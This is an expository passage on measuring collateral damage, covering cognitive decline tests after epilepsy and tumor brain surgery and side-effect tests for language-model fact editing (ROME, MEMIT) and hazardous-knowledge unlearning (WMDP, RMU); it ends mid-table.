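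Rosengarth and colleagues tried to test more with each item by showing a picture with a verb and asking for a complete sentence, which requires grammar as well as word-finding. Healthy people took 2.5 seconds on average. All 24 surgical patients managed the task, and stimulation produced grammatical errors in some of them that naming alone might not have revealed. But when the researchers tested 13 of the patients a few days after surgery, they found a significant decline in the ability to list words from a category, which the new task had not tested.

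### The 2026 sentence battery

Rapp, Pieperhoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *A novel high-resolution test battery for language mapping in awake craniotomy* that the tests in common use are too coarse. Nearly all of them test single words, but people mostly communicate in sentences. The main exception is the Token Test, in which patients follow instructions about colored shapes. It dates from the early 1960s, and its score does not distinguish between types of sentence.

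Their own battery has six tests in three matched pairs. The patient hears and reads a German sentence on a tablet, then presses one of two pictures. In one pair, an easy item is "The woman who is pushing the girl is blond" and a hard one is "The woman who the girl is pushing is blond". Someone who assumes the first person mentioned is doing the pushing will get only the easy item right. The German versions have the same number of words and syllables, so length can't explain a difference in scores. The other pairs use questions and comparisons of quantity.

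Of 464 patients admitted for awake surgery, 48 completed all six new tests and 11 standard ones both before and after the operation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Tests | Mean before | Mean after | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3 | 82.5 | 97.1 | 94.4 |
| Simple sentences | 96.2 | 88.8 | 98.1 | 95.0 |
| Complex sentences | 74.8 | 60.4 | 79.2 | 64.6 |

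Rapp and colleagues conclude that the complex sentences are the most sensitive tests. The scores before surgery support this, because people without brain damage make no errors on these sentences. It is less clear that the complex sentences are better at detecting harm from the operation, because the mean fell by 14.4 points on them and 11.8 on the standard tests, which is not a large difference.

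The medians support the new battery more strongly than the means do. They fell by about 15 points on the complex sentences and less than 3 on the standard tests. A few patients probably did very badly on the standard tests after surgery, one of them scoring only 3%, and pulled the mean down while most patients barely changed. Many more patients seem to have lost ground on the complex sentences. Only the changes in individual patients could confirm this. The 48 patients who finished everything were also probably fitter than the rest.

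Rapp and colleagues have begun using the battery during operations but have not yet published the results. Its difficulty could cause false alarms. If a patient already gets a quarter of the items wrong, the rule of two failures in three would flag about 16% of harmless sites. The rule could also miss sites that matter, because patients choose between two pictures. If stimulation wiped out a patient's understanding completely, the patient would still guess right half the time, and the rule would miss half of these sites.

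## Measuring decline after epilepsy surgery

Memory takes too long to test during a four-second burst of stimulation, so teams that operate on the temporal lobe for epilepsy rely on tests before and after surgery. They have tested many patients who had similar operations and have worked out how to decide whether a lower score means the patient got worse.

The surgeon usually removes the front part of one temporal lobe, often with the hippocampus and amygdala on that side. Patients have this surgery because drugs don't control their seizures, and *Cross‐material memory prediction* reports that about two-thirds become seizure-free. The other temporal lobe stays in place, so amnesia as severe as H.M.'s is rare. But the left hemisphere handles language in most people, and many patients who lose part of the left temporal lobe do worse afterwards at verbal memory (recalling a story or a list of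 words) and at naming (finding the word for something they recognize).

### Telling a decline from noise

Suppose a patient scores 52 on a memory test before surgery and 47 after it. The fall could be a real loss, but scores also drift from day to day with sleep, mood and luck. Practice pushes the other way, since people usually do better on a test the second time. The reliable change index takes account of both:

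reliable change index = (after − before − practice gain) / (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

The practice gain is the average improvement when people who did not have the operation take the test a second time. SD, the standard deviation, measures how widely people's scores differ. The reliability, r, is the correlation between first and second scores in people who have not changed, and it would equal 1 if the test had no random error.

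The formula's denominator is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. The error in a single score has a standard deviation of SD × √(1 − r). A before-and-after difference contains two such errors. If they are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the combined error is √2 times as large.

On an invented test with an SD of 5, a reliability of 0.9 and a practice gain of 1, the denominator of the index is 5 × √0.2, or 2.24. The patient's corrected change is 47 − 52 − 1, or −6, so the index is −6 / 2.24 = −2.7. That is well below the usual cutoff for a decline, −1.645, which is set so that only 5% of people with no real change would fall below it by chance. With a reliability of 0.7, the same scores would give an index of −1.55, and the loss would not count as reliable.

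Ignoring practice effects hides smaller losses. A patient whose score drops from 52 to 49 has an index of −4 / 2.24, or −1.79, which counts as a decline. Without the correction for practice, the index is −1.34, and the doctor would conclude that the score had not reliably changed.

Researchers have to estimate the practice gain from people who have not had the operation. The average change among surgical patients includes the average harm of the operation, so subtracting it would remove that harm from everyone's result. Healthy volunteers are easiest to recruit, but they may benefit more from practice than people with epilepsy do, which would make the correction too large and produce false declines. People with epilepsy who have not had surgery make a better comparison.

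Researchers also choose the cutoff. *Long‐term memory trajectories in seizure‐free patients following epilepsy surgery for hippocampal sclerosis*, which follows patients for at least ten years, uses 1.645 in both directions. *Cognitive Sequelae of Silent Ischemic Lesions Following Carotid Artery Stenting*, which studies patients who had a different procedure, uses 1.0. About 16% of people with no real change would cross a cutoff of 1.0 in each direction, so the two papers' rates of decline are not comparable.

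A more elaborate method predicts each patient's second score from the first, sometimes also using age or education, and measures how far the actual score falls below the prediction. People who do unusually well the first time, partly through luck, tend to do a little worse the next time, and this method allows for that. Conradi, Behrens and colleagues (2020) developed norms of both kinds for a German test battery in *Assessing Cognitive Change and Quality of Life 12 Months After Epilepsy Surgery*.

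Testers can also reduce practice effects with parallel forms, which are versions of a test with different items of equal difficulty. A patient might learn one word list before surgery and another afterwards. Some practice gain remains because the patient still knows how the test works, even though remembering the first list doesn't help. If the second list is two points harder, every patient's second score will be two points too low. Giving half the patients the lists in reverse order corrects the group average, but each patient's measured change is still off by two points in one direction or the other.

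### How many patients decline

The standard figures come from Sherman, Wiebe and colleagues (2011), in *Neuropsychological outcomes after epilepsy surgery*. They found 193 articles on patients' cognitive test results and kept 23, each of which had at least 20 patients and measured change with a reliable change index or the regression method. After surgery on the left temporal lobe, 44% of patients declined in verbal memory, compared with 20% after surgery on the right. Naming declined in 34% of patients after left-sided surgery and improved in 4%.

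Few patients declined in IQ, attention or executive functioning (planning and control), and 27% of those who had left-sided surgery improved in verbal fluency, the ability to list many words of a given kind. *Long-Term Neuropsychological Outcomes Following Temporal Lobe Epilepsy Surgery* describes a similar pattern in patients followed for more than five years. One study found that intelligence had not worsened, and two found a slight improvement. Five found that memory declined more after left-sided than right-sided surgery. An intelligence test alone would not have detected this memory loss, the main harm from the operation, just as it did not detect H.M.'s.

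Sherman and colleagues also found that patients seldom reported a decline. Some reported improvement in memory and language, where the tests had found losses. Perhaps many of the losses are too small to matter in daily life, or perhaps relief from seizures makes people feel sharper than they are. Either way, doctors can't replace testing with asking patients how they feel, and they can't judge from a reliable decline on a test how much the patient will mind it.

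*Estimating risk of word-finding problems in adults undergoing epilepsy surgery*, a larger study by Busch, Floden and colleagues, covered 875 adults. All took the Boston Naming Test, in which patients name line drawings of objects ranging from common to rare. After left temporal surgery, 41% declined reliably, and 17% lost more than 11 of the test's 60 points. After right-sided surgery, 5% declined reliably, which is the rate chance alone would produce at the usual cutoff. The right-sided patients serve as a check on the method because they also had brain surgery and took the same test twice. By the same standard, the 20% rate of verbal memory decline after right-sided surgery is too high to be only noise.

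A false-alarm rate of 5% is tolerable for one test but becomes a problem in a long battery, whether the subject is a patient or an edited model. If a patient with no real change takes 20 tests with independent errors, the chance of at least one false decline is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Errors on related tests tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure somewhat. A stricter cutoff of about −2.8 on each test would keep the overall chance near 5%, but then even the patient who fell from 52 to 47 would not count as having declined.

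Testers usually do better to decide in advance which functions are most at risk, such as naming and verbal memory after left-sided surgery, and keep the ordinary cutoff for those. If a test of some other function shows a decline, the tester can repeat it with a parallel form. A second low score is good evidence of a real decline, although a score that was high by chance before surgery would exaggerate the decline in both comparisons.

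Group averages create the opposite problem, because they can stay level while some patients get much worse. If three patients in a group of ten lose 7 points each and the other seven gain 3, the average does not move. Something similar happened in *Memory network plasticity after temporal lobe resection*. Patients with left-sided epilepsy had no significant average decline in verbal learning a year after surgery, yet 29% of them declined significantly in verbal memory. In *Resection of dominant fusiform gyrus is associated with decline of naming function*, 121 patients lost an average of 6% on the Boston Naming Test after left temporal surgery, but 40 of them lost more than 10%, and 7 lost more than 30%.

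The rate also depends on when patients take the test. *Temporal Lobe Resective Surgery for Medically Intractable Epilepsy* lists rates of memory loss from 5% in one group of patients to 51% in another. In a third group, the rate of verbal memory decline fell from 22% a month after surgery to 11% after a year. Naming can recover too. Walther, Reindl and colleagues (2024), in *Object naming after epilepsy surgery in the dominant left temporal lobe*, found that fewer than half of their patients declined and that the deficit was permanent in 26%. Patients who had lost fewer than 10 items at first had a good chance of recovering. Verbal memory is less predictable. According to *Dynamic patterns of verbal memory function after an initial decline*, most studies stop after 6 to 12 months. Of the few longer ones, some found that memory then held steady and others found that it declined again.

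### The choice of naming test

A test can miss a loss when a patient scores near the top or bottom of its scale. If a naming test contains only easy pictures, a patient with a large vocabulary can lose hundreds of rarer words and still name every picture. This ceiling effect probably affected the standard language tests that Rapp and colleagues used, on which the median patient scored 97% before surgery. A floor effect occurs when a patient's score has too little room to fall. On the invented test above, a score has to fall by at least 3 points to count as a decline, so a patient who starts with 2 points can never show one.

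Patients with better memory before surgery lose more of it, which is one of the most consistent findings in this field. Some of the effect is probably real, because removing tissue that works well does more harm than removing tissue that has already failed. But patients who score near the bottom of the test before surgery have few points to lose (a floor effect), and those who score high are more likely to have scored above their true ability by luck. Either problem would produce the same pattern even if everyone lost the same amount of memory.

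Measured decline also depends on how a test asks for a word. Hamberger, Seidel and colleagues (2009), in *Differential Effects of Standard Anteromedial Temporal Lobe Resection*, compared naming from pictures with naming from spoken descriptions. They tested 25 patients who had surgery on the left side and 20 who had it on the right, before the operation and about a year later. The left-sided group declined on four of five measures of picture naming but on none for naming from descriptions. The right-sided group did not decline on either type of naming. The researchers had predicted these results because they suspected that picture naming depends on the hippocampal region, which the surgeon removes, and that the cortex for naming from descriptions tends to lie slightly behind the removed area.

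Later studies with more patients did find a decline in naming from descriptions. In *Changes in Definition Naming for Common and Proper Nouns*, Swanson, Conant and colleagues (2018) asked 52 patients, six months after left-sided surgery, to name things from descriptions such as "jewelry for the finger". Scores fell significantly in every category of word. Picture naming fell by 17.7%, more than any category of description except famous people. Ferguson, Hogue and Busch (2018), in *Auditory and Visual Naming Performance in Patients With Temporal Lobe Epilepsy*, also found declines on both kinds of test in 55 patients who had surgery on the language side of the brain.

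Surgery most likely harms both kinds of naming, but picture naming more. With only 25 left-sided patients, Hamberger and colleagues could easily have missed a small average decline, and their patients had also had longer to recover. The distinction still matters to patients. Hamberger and colleagues think naming from descriptions may be closer to how people find words in everyday life, so a doctor who gives only the picture test may overstate the practical harm.

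A test that is better at detecting problems before surgery may not be better at measuring decline afterward. *Naming outcomes of anterior temporal lobectomy in epilepsy patients* (2012), a review of 21 articles, concludes that naming from descriptions is more sensitive than the Boston Naming Test to the word-finding trouble people with temporal lobe epilepsy have before surgery. But the review found no reports that patients got worse at naming from descriptions after surgery.

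Ruff, Swanson and colleagues (2003), in *Predictors of Naming Decline After Dominant Temporal Lobectomy*, gave the Boston Naming Test to 47 patients who had surgery on the language side of the brain and 73 who had it on the other side. The language-side group lost an average of 6.72 points, while the other group gained 2.03. If that gain was a practice effect, the language-side group's real loss was closer to 9 points. Patients whose epilepsy began late lost 11.04 points, compared with 2.58 for those whose epilepsy began early.

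Ruff and colleagues then analyzed individual words and found that patients were more likely to lose those typically learned later in life. The correlation between a word's usual age of learning and the share of patients who lost it had a magnitude of 0.52 in the late-onset group and 0.35 in the early-onset group. Both correlations are negative in the abstract, which taken literally would mean the opposite, but the abstract explicitly concludes that later-learned words were more likely to be lost, so the sign probably comes from how they coded the data. A short naming test of words that children know would miss much of this loss.

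Names of people are an even narrower case, and the best evidence comes from tumor surgery. The uncinate fasciculus is a C-shaped bundle of fibers that connects the front of the temporal lobe to the frontal lobe. *Is the left uncinate fasciculus essential for language?* (2009) describes 13 patients who lost at least part of it in awake operations. Stimulating it never disturbed their language, and all 13 had a language deficit after surgery but recovered. The paper concludes that the bundle is not always essential for language, but it notes that surgeons can't test every language function during an operation and recommends more sensitive tasks.

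Papagno, Miracapillo and colleagues used one such task, naming famous faces, in *What is the role of the uncinate fasciculus?* (2011). Of their 44 patients, 18 had lost the uncinate fasciculus. Three months after surgery, those 18 were significantly worse than the others at naming both famous faces and objects. They still knew who the people were but could not find the names. The follow-up paper, *Long-term proper name anomia after removal of the uncinate fasciculus* (2016), reported on 17 patients after 9 to 12 months. Object naming had returned to its pre-surgery level, but the patients without the uncinate fasciculus still had trouble with people's names, which a test of object naming alone would have missed.

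That result is only suggestive, since it comes from 17 patients and has a p-value of 0.032, and the uncinate fasciculus may not be the cause. Burkhardt, Duffau and Herbet (2025), in *Networks for proper versus common name retrieval*, point out that Papagno and colleagues did not examine a neighboring bundle, the inferior longitudinal fasciculus. In a newer study of 58 patients, trouble with famous names was linked to damage to that bundle but not to damage to the uncinate fasciculus.

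The loss of people's names is better established than its location. Burkhardt and colleagues describe three tumor patients who all still had trouble with famous names three months after surgery, although only one still had trouble with common nouns. One of the other two, A.H., had no difficulty with any other function the examiners tested. Swanson and colleagues' epilepsy patients fit this pattern, since their largest decline among the spoken descriptions, 18.9%, was for famous people. This loss is hard to work around in conversation because a person's name has no synonym, whereas a speaker who can't find the word "blueberry" can describe the fruit or use another word.

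### Predicting a patient's loss

Because the risk varies so much, doctors try to estimate it for each patient before surgery. CURE Epilepsy's *Researchers ID Factors Predictive of Naming Decline After Epilepsy Surgery* (2019) describes a model built from 719 patients and checked on 138 from other hospitals. The model predicts naming decline from the side of surgery, age at surgery, age when the epilepsy began, sex, education and the naming score before surgery.

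Similar models for verbal memory use different information for different tests. Milligan (2022), in *What's in Your Nomogram?*, reports that the model for learning a word list uses the side of surgery, the earlier score and whether the surgeon removes the hippocampus. The models for recalling stories and word pairs use education instead of hippocampus removal. Their c-statistics ranged from 0.76 to 0.81, which means that, given one patient who declined and one who did not, a model would assign the higher risk to the patient who declined about four times in five. Guessing would do so half the time. Cleveland Clinic's *New nomograms personalize risk assessment for verbal memory decline after epilepsy surgery* says that the clinic's doctors use the models and that free calculators are available online.

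These models make predictions from the outcomes of similar patients, whereas the Wada test temporarily simulates the loss in the patient who will have the surgery. A doctor injects an anesthetic, usually amobarbital, into the carotid artery on one side of the neck, which disables much of the hemisphere on that side for a few minutes. *Comparison of Language and Memory Lateralization by Functional MRI and Wada Test* describes a procedure in which the patient names objects and answers questions while the drug is working. About 160 seconds after the injection, the patient sees eight items to remember, and the examiner tests the patient's memory of them ten minutes after the injection. If the patient remembers few items after an injection on the side of the planned surgery, the other hemisphere may not be able to support memory alone.

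*Wada test results contribute to the prediction of change in verbal learning* found that the results helped predict memory after surgery in 56 patients. But the test simulates surgery only crudely. It silences far more tissue than the surgeon will remove, it lasts only minutes, and it has only eight items, so a single lapse changes the score by an eighth. It can also miss part of the hippocampus, the structure that matters most. *The contribution of posterior circulation to memory function* explains that this part gets its blood from an artery at the back of the brain, which the drug does not reach in most people. In about a quarter of people, that artery branches off the carotid on one side, so the same injection can silence more of the hippocampus in one patient than in another.

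The injection is also invasive. Functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow while a patient does a task, has nearly replaced it for finding which side of the brain handles language. According to *Selective correlation of hippocampal volumes with WADA memory scores*, doctors trust the scans less for memory, partly because they don't always agree with the Wada test. A scan shows which areas are active during a task, but it doesn't show whether the patient could manage without them.

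## Editing single facts in a language model

The smallest targeted change a developer can make to a language model is to alter one fact. This change, called a model edit, replaces the fact instead of deleting it, but it carries the same risk of collateral damage as a removal. For example, a researcher might edit a model to place the Louvre in Rome. Researchers often test edits with false facts like this because the model is very unlikely to have learned them from its training text.

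### How an edit works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The models they studied are stacks of layers, and each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. In each layer, an attention module copies information between tokens, and a feed-forward module processes each token's vector separately.

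To find where a model stores its facts, they ran it three times on the same sentence. For the Louvre, the procedure would go like this:

1. The model reads "The Louvre is in the city of" and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves all the internal vectors.
2. The model reads the sentence again, but the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Louvre". "Paris" becomes much less probable.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but restores one internal vector to its saved value. If "Paris" becomes probable again, that vector helps to carry the fact.

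Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward modules in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect, so ROME edits one of those. These results don't establish that the place where tracing finds a fact is also the best place to edit it.

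ROME treats a weight matrix W in the chosen module as a store of keys and values. A key is a vector that encodes a subject, and multiplying it by W gives a value, a vector that encodes what the model knows about that subject. The researcher computes the Louvre's key, k₁, by averaging over 50 short random texts that end in "the Louvre". A search then finds a new value, v₁, that makes the model answer "Rome". The search also penalizes changes in how the model completes "The Louvre is a", so that the model still treats it as a museum. Finally, the researcher changes the matrix:

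new W = W + (v₁ − Wk₁)(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

C, estimated from Wikipedia, describes how keys vary and overlap in ordinary text. The added term is a product of two vectors, so it is a rank-one matrix. Multiplying the new W by k₁ gives exactly v₁.

The same formula gives an edit's effect on other subjects. For a subject with key k₂, the module's output shifts by (v₁ − Wk₁) multiplied by k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁. This ratio is 1 for the Louvre and 0 for a subject whose key doesn't overlap with the Louvre's. If another Paris museum had a ratio of 0.3, it would get 30% of the change intended for the Louvre.

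ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of facts. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, six of them in the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J. In each layer, it chooses weights that minimize the total squared error over old and new facts together, so it stores each new fact only approximately. Of 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, 98.9% succeeded, compared with 50.2% when ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row. The test measures only which of two answers is more probable, so ROME's result is no better than chance.

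### The original tests

Meng, Bau and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false facts. It has three main scores:

- **Success:** whether the model now gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris" for the Louvre.
- **Paraphrase:** whether it still does so when the researcher rewords the sentence.
- **Neighborhood:** whether it still prefers "Paris" for other things that really are in Paris.

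On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9% for success, 99.1% for paraphrase and 78.9% for neighborhood. The unedited model's neighborhood score was 83.0%, so the edits seemed to do little harm. Training one layer on the new fact succeeded every time but cut the neighborhood score to 10.3%.

An older test, zsRE, measures how accurately a model answers questions about randomly chosen facts unrelated to the edit. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% both before and after editing with ROME. Meng and colleagues warned that this score is not sensitive to damage, because an edit is most likely to affect related subjects. They also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from edited models. The volunteers found the ROME-edited model's text somewhat less fluent than that of a model edited by constrained fine-tuning (further training that limits how far each weight can move). None of the automatic scores showed this difference.

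### Stricter tests of side effects

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem that CounterFact misses. After a ROME edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome, a small version of GPT-2 could complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt also mentioned the Louvre. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts never mention the edited subject, so they don't trigger this error. The paper's version, CounterFact+, puts the edited fact in front of each prompt, as in "The Louvre is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in". The table gives the percentage of neighborhood prompts on which GPT-J still preferred the right answer.

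| Version of GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited model also loses 20 points, probably because a sentence about Rome makes "Rome" a more likely answer for any model. It is therefore fairer to compare each edited model with the unedited one on the same prompts. By that measure, ROME scores 4 points lower on the original prompts and 30 lower on the new ones, and MEMIT scores 1 and 23 points lower. Constrained fine-tuning scores only 4 and 9 points lower, but it performs poorly on paraphrases.

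Both versions of the test compare only two answers, so they would miss an edit that also made "Vatican" more likely. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the edit. Some recent work does the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) also counts how many of the model's top choices stay the same. *KLOD* (2026) argues that small shifts in these probabilities may build up over many edits until answers change.

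Other tests check facts connected to the edit. An edit that moves the Louvre to Rome should also move it to Italy, but should not change its opening date. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built the RippleEdits benchmark around this distinction in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. It has six kinds of question, most of them illustrated here with the Louvre. The preservation row instead uses the paper's example of giving the musician Prince an extra sibling, because preservation needs a fact with several answers.

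| Kind of test | Example question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Which country is the Louvre in? | Changes to Italy |
| Compositionality I | Who is mayor of the Louvre's city? | Changes to the mayor of Rome |
| Compositionality II | Which city is the Mona Lisa's museum in? | Changes to Rome |
| Subject aliasing | Where is the Musée du Louvre? | Changes to Rome |
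| Preservation | Who are Prince's other siblings? | Stays the same |
| Relation specificity | When did the Louvre open? | Stays the same |

The benchmark covers 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with about 19 to 27 questions per edit. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. An edit with no side effects would therefore score 100% on relation specificity. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.6% and MEMIT 39.1%. After one successful edit, the model typically failed about three in five of these questions about other facts on the same subject.

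ROME's design may explain why the edit damages other facts about the Louvre. All facts about the Louvre share the key k₁, so the edit replaces the value for all of them, and the search for v₁ protects only the completion of "The Louvre is a". The neighborhood test can't detect this damage because its prompts cover only other subjects.

A false premise may confuse the model however it is introduced, which could explain some of the loss. Cohen and colleagues tested this by leaving the weights alone and putting the new fact in the prompt, starting with "Imagine that". For popular subjects, LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, then kept 78.0% of the facts that should have stayed the same. It kept 20.6% when ROME was used instead, so most of the damage came from the edit. RippleEdits covers only facts within two steps of the edit, so it does not test whether moving the Louvre changes the model's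 answers about something remote, such as the population of Poland.

### Sudden collapse and the perplexity alarm

The damage grows when researchers make one edit after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that GPT-J's neighborhood score fell steadily as ROME or MEMIT edits accumulated. The model also forgot earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

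A single edit can also make a whole model collapse. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to make CounterFact's edits one at a time, starting from a fresh copy of the model each time. Of these edits, 85 caused collapse in GPT-J, 77 in GPT-2 XL and 21 in Llama-2-7B. The worst-hit models did little better than guessing on standard tests. In the two GPT models, the subject of these edits was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt. The edits that caused collapse were less than 0.4% of the collection for each model, so earlier researchers who averaged over many edits could easily have missed them. When Yang and colleagues applied the 107 most troublesome edits in sequence, the model collapsed within 60 edits for nearly every combination of editing method and model.

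Running a full set of benchmarks after each edit would take too long, so they proposed measuring perplexity on a fixed set of texts as a warning sign. Fifty sentences were enough for a quick check, and they treated a perplexity above 1,000 as a sign of collapse. To test this measure, they produced 23 edited versions of each of three models, with perplexities ranging from normal to about 50,000. Versions with higher perplexity generally did worse on the benchmarks.

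Perplexity is good at detecting a collapsed model because such a model predicts almost every token badly. But perplexity is an average, so it changes little when an edit damages only a few facts. If none of the fifty sentences mentions the Louvre, an edit could erase everything the model had learned about the museum without affecting the score.

In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an edit that changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto in GPT-2 XL left the model's perplexity at 68.38, compared with 68.39 before. But the edited model failed a check on an unrelated question. Yang and colleagues treat this as evidence against the unrelated-question check, since the model was otherwise stable. That is reasonable for detecting collapse, but someone looking for narrow damage would want to know about the changed answer.

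Larger losses can also leave perplexity below the threshold. After 107 ordinary MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from 37 to 100, a tenth of the threshold. Its accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%, while its accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell only from 78% to 71%. A lower threshold would have revealed the damage, but not that factual recall had declined the most.

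### Newer methods and more realistic tests

Researchers have since found that even the success scores were too high. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to correct models' wrong answers to real questions. Six methods, including a repaired version of ROME, corrected an average of 38.5% of the wrong answers in Llama-2-7B, whereas the usual tests gave success rates of about 96%.

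They traced much of the gap to two testing practices. Testers fed the model the correct start of an answer before having it predict the next token, so an early mistake could not affect the rest. Testers also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid cases where a model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating his name. In one comparison on Llama-3-8B, ROME's success rate dropped from 95.4% to 47.8% when testers let the output run until the model ended it.

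After 1,000 consecutive edits, the average success rate across methods and models was about 9%, or about 3% excluding one form of fine-tuning. On average, 21.3% of answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. That figure is misleadingly high because it includes GRACE, a method that stores edits in an added module and leaves the original weights alone. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer, but only about 2% of its edits worked. Excluding GRACE, an average of about 4% of unrelated answers stayed the same.

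The same problem affects comparisons between editing and unlearning. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the unlearning method ReLearn with AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that tries to confine changes to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. The study tested 13 models with up to 123 billion weights on facts arranged in a hierarchy, from broad topics such as the DNA double helix down to details such as its discovery date. Editing tended to spread to related facts that should have stayed the same, while unlearning often didn't spread far enough. In open-ended answers, the rate of over-spreading was 35% after editing and 15% after unlearning, and the rate of contradiction was 30% after editing and 12% after unlearning. The paper is inconsistent about whether edits to broad topics or edits to details spread more.

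Unlearning may look safer on these figures only because it changed less. The benchmark's questions have four options, so guessing would get 25% right. With ten training examples, Llama-3-8B answered 25% of the targeted questions correctly after editing and 16.7% after unlearning. Neither method clearly taught the model the new facts, so a low rate of side effects here is weak evidence of precision.

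*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation for the damage. A model's internal vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The relative size of a change in any direction is |c| / (σ/√n), where c is the change that the edit causes in that direction and σ/√n is the typical size of the model's activity there, measured over n inputs. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, σ was about 128 million times larger in the strongest direction than in the weakest. A change too small to notice in the strongest direction could therefore be much larger than the typical activity in the weakest. This explains how a small edit could do wide damage, but it doesn't prove that it happens this way, because the paper does not assume that the weak directions carry meaning. In the paper's experiments, editing the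 weights consistently harmed core abilities. A simple system that looked up new facts and added them to the prompt did better under every condition.

Some newer editors do much better on the standard measures. The method in *ALOE* (2026) kept at least 98% of answers to out-of-scope prompts unchanged over sequences of up to 1,301 edits, on three models and three benchmarks. ROME and MEMIT collapsed on two of those models. But each of ALOE's scores pools many out-of-scope prompts, so a high score could still mask a concentrated loss, such as damage to other facts about an edited subject. Other new methods degrade after fewer edits. The one in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) outperformed competing methods on Llama-3.1-8B for up to 20 edits, but its overall score fell from 67.3% to 59.2% by the fortieth.

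Model editing has mostly stayed in research. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) notes that developers often trust editing less than systems that look facts up, and attributes this mainly to poor testing for side effects. Better tests may not all count against editing, since *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) found that older methods generalized in unexpected ways when researchers tried them on the latest models in ordinary chat. It notes that many different models could fit the same edit equally well, so the edit alone doesn't determine how the model will answer unfamiliar questions.

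*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that ROME and MEMIT work by making the model attend excessively to the edited subject, and that they leave the old fact in place. This is a further drawback for a developer who wants to remove knowledge. Researchers trained a mask on only a few edits to block a small part of the network, and it recovered the original answers for other edited facts too.

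## Removing hazardous biology knowledge from a language model

A model edit targets one fact, but a developer who wants to keep a model from helping anyone make biological weapons has to remove a whole field of expert knowledge, which shares much of its vocabulary with ordinary medicine. Much of the research on this problem uses a test and a removal method that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced together in *The WMDP Benchmark*.

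### The benchmark and the method

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge one step away, such as expert-level virology. They assumed that a model without this knowledge would be little help in building a weapon. As a check, they used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. A model's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after the removal. Developers still use the benchmark to measure hazardous knowledge, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 78% to 86% for four open models.

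The removal method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), is a form of activation perturbation. For biology, the forget set consists of the research papers behind the test questions, and the retain set is Wikipedia text. At one chosen layer, training minimizes this sum, averaged over tokens:

loss = ‖h(forget token) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain token) − h₀(retain token)‖²

Here h is the activation vector in the model under training, and h₀ is the vector that the original model computes for the same token. The vector u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed during training. The first term scrambles the activations for hazardous text, and a large c also makes them too big for the later layers to process properly. The second term protects the activations for ordinary text, and α sets how strongly it does so. For Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, Li and colleagues set α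 to 1,200 and changed weights in only three layers.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the researchers removed both biology and cybersecurity knowledge. The last four rows come from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), the 57-subject test.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
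| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

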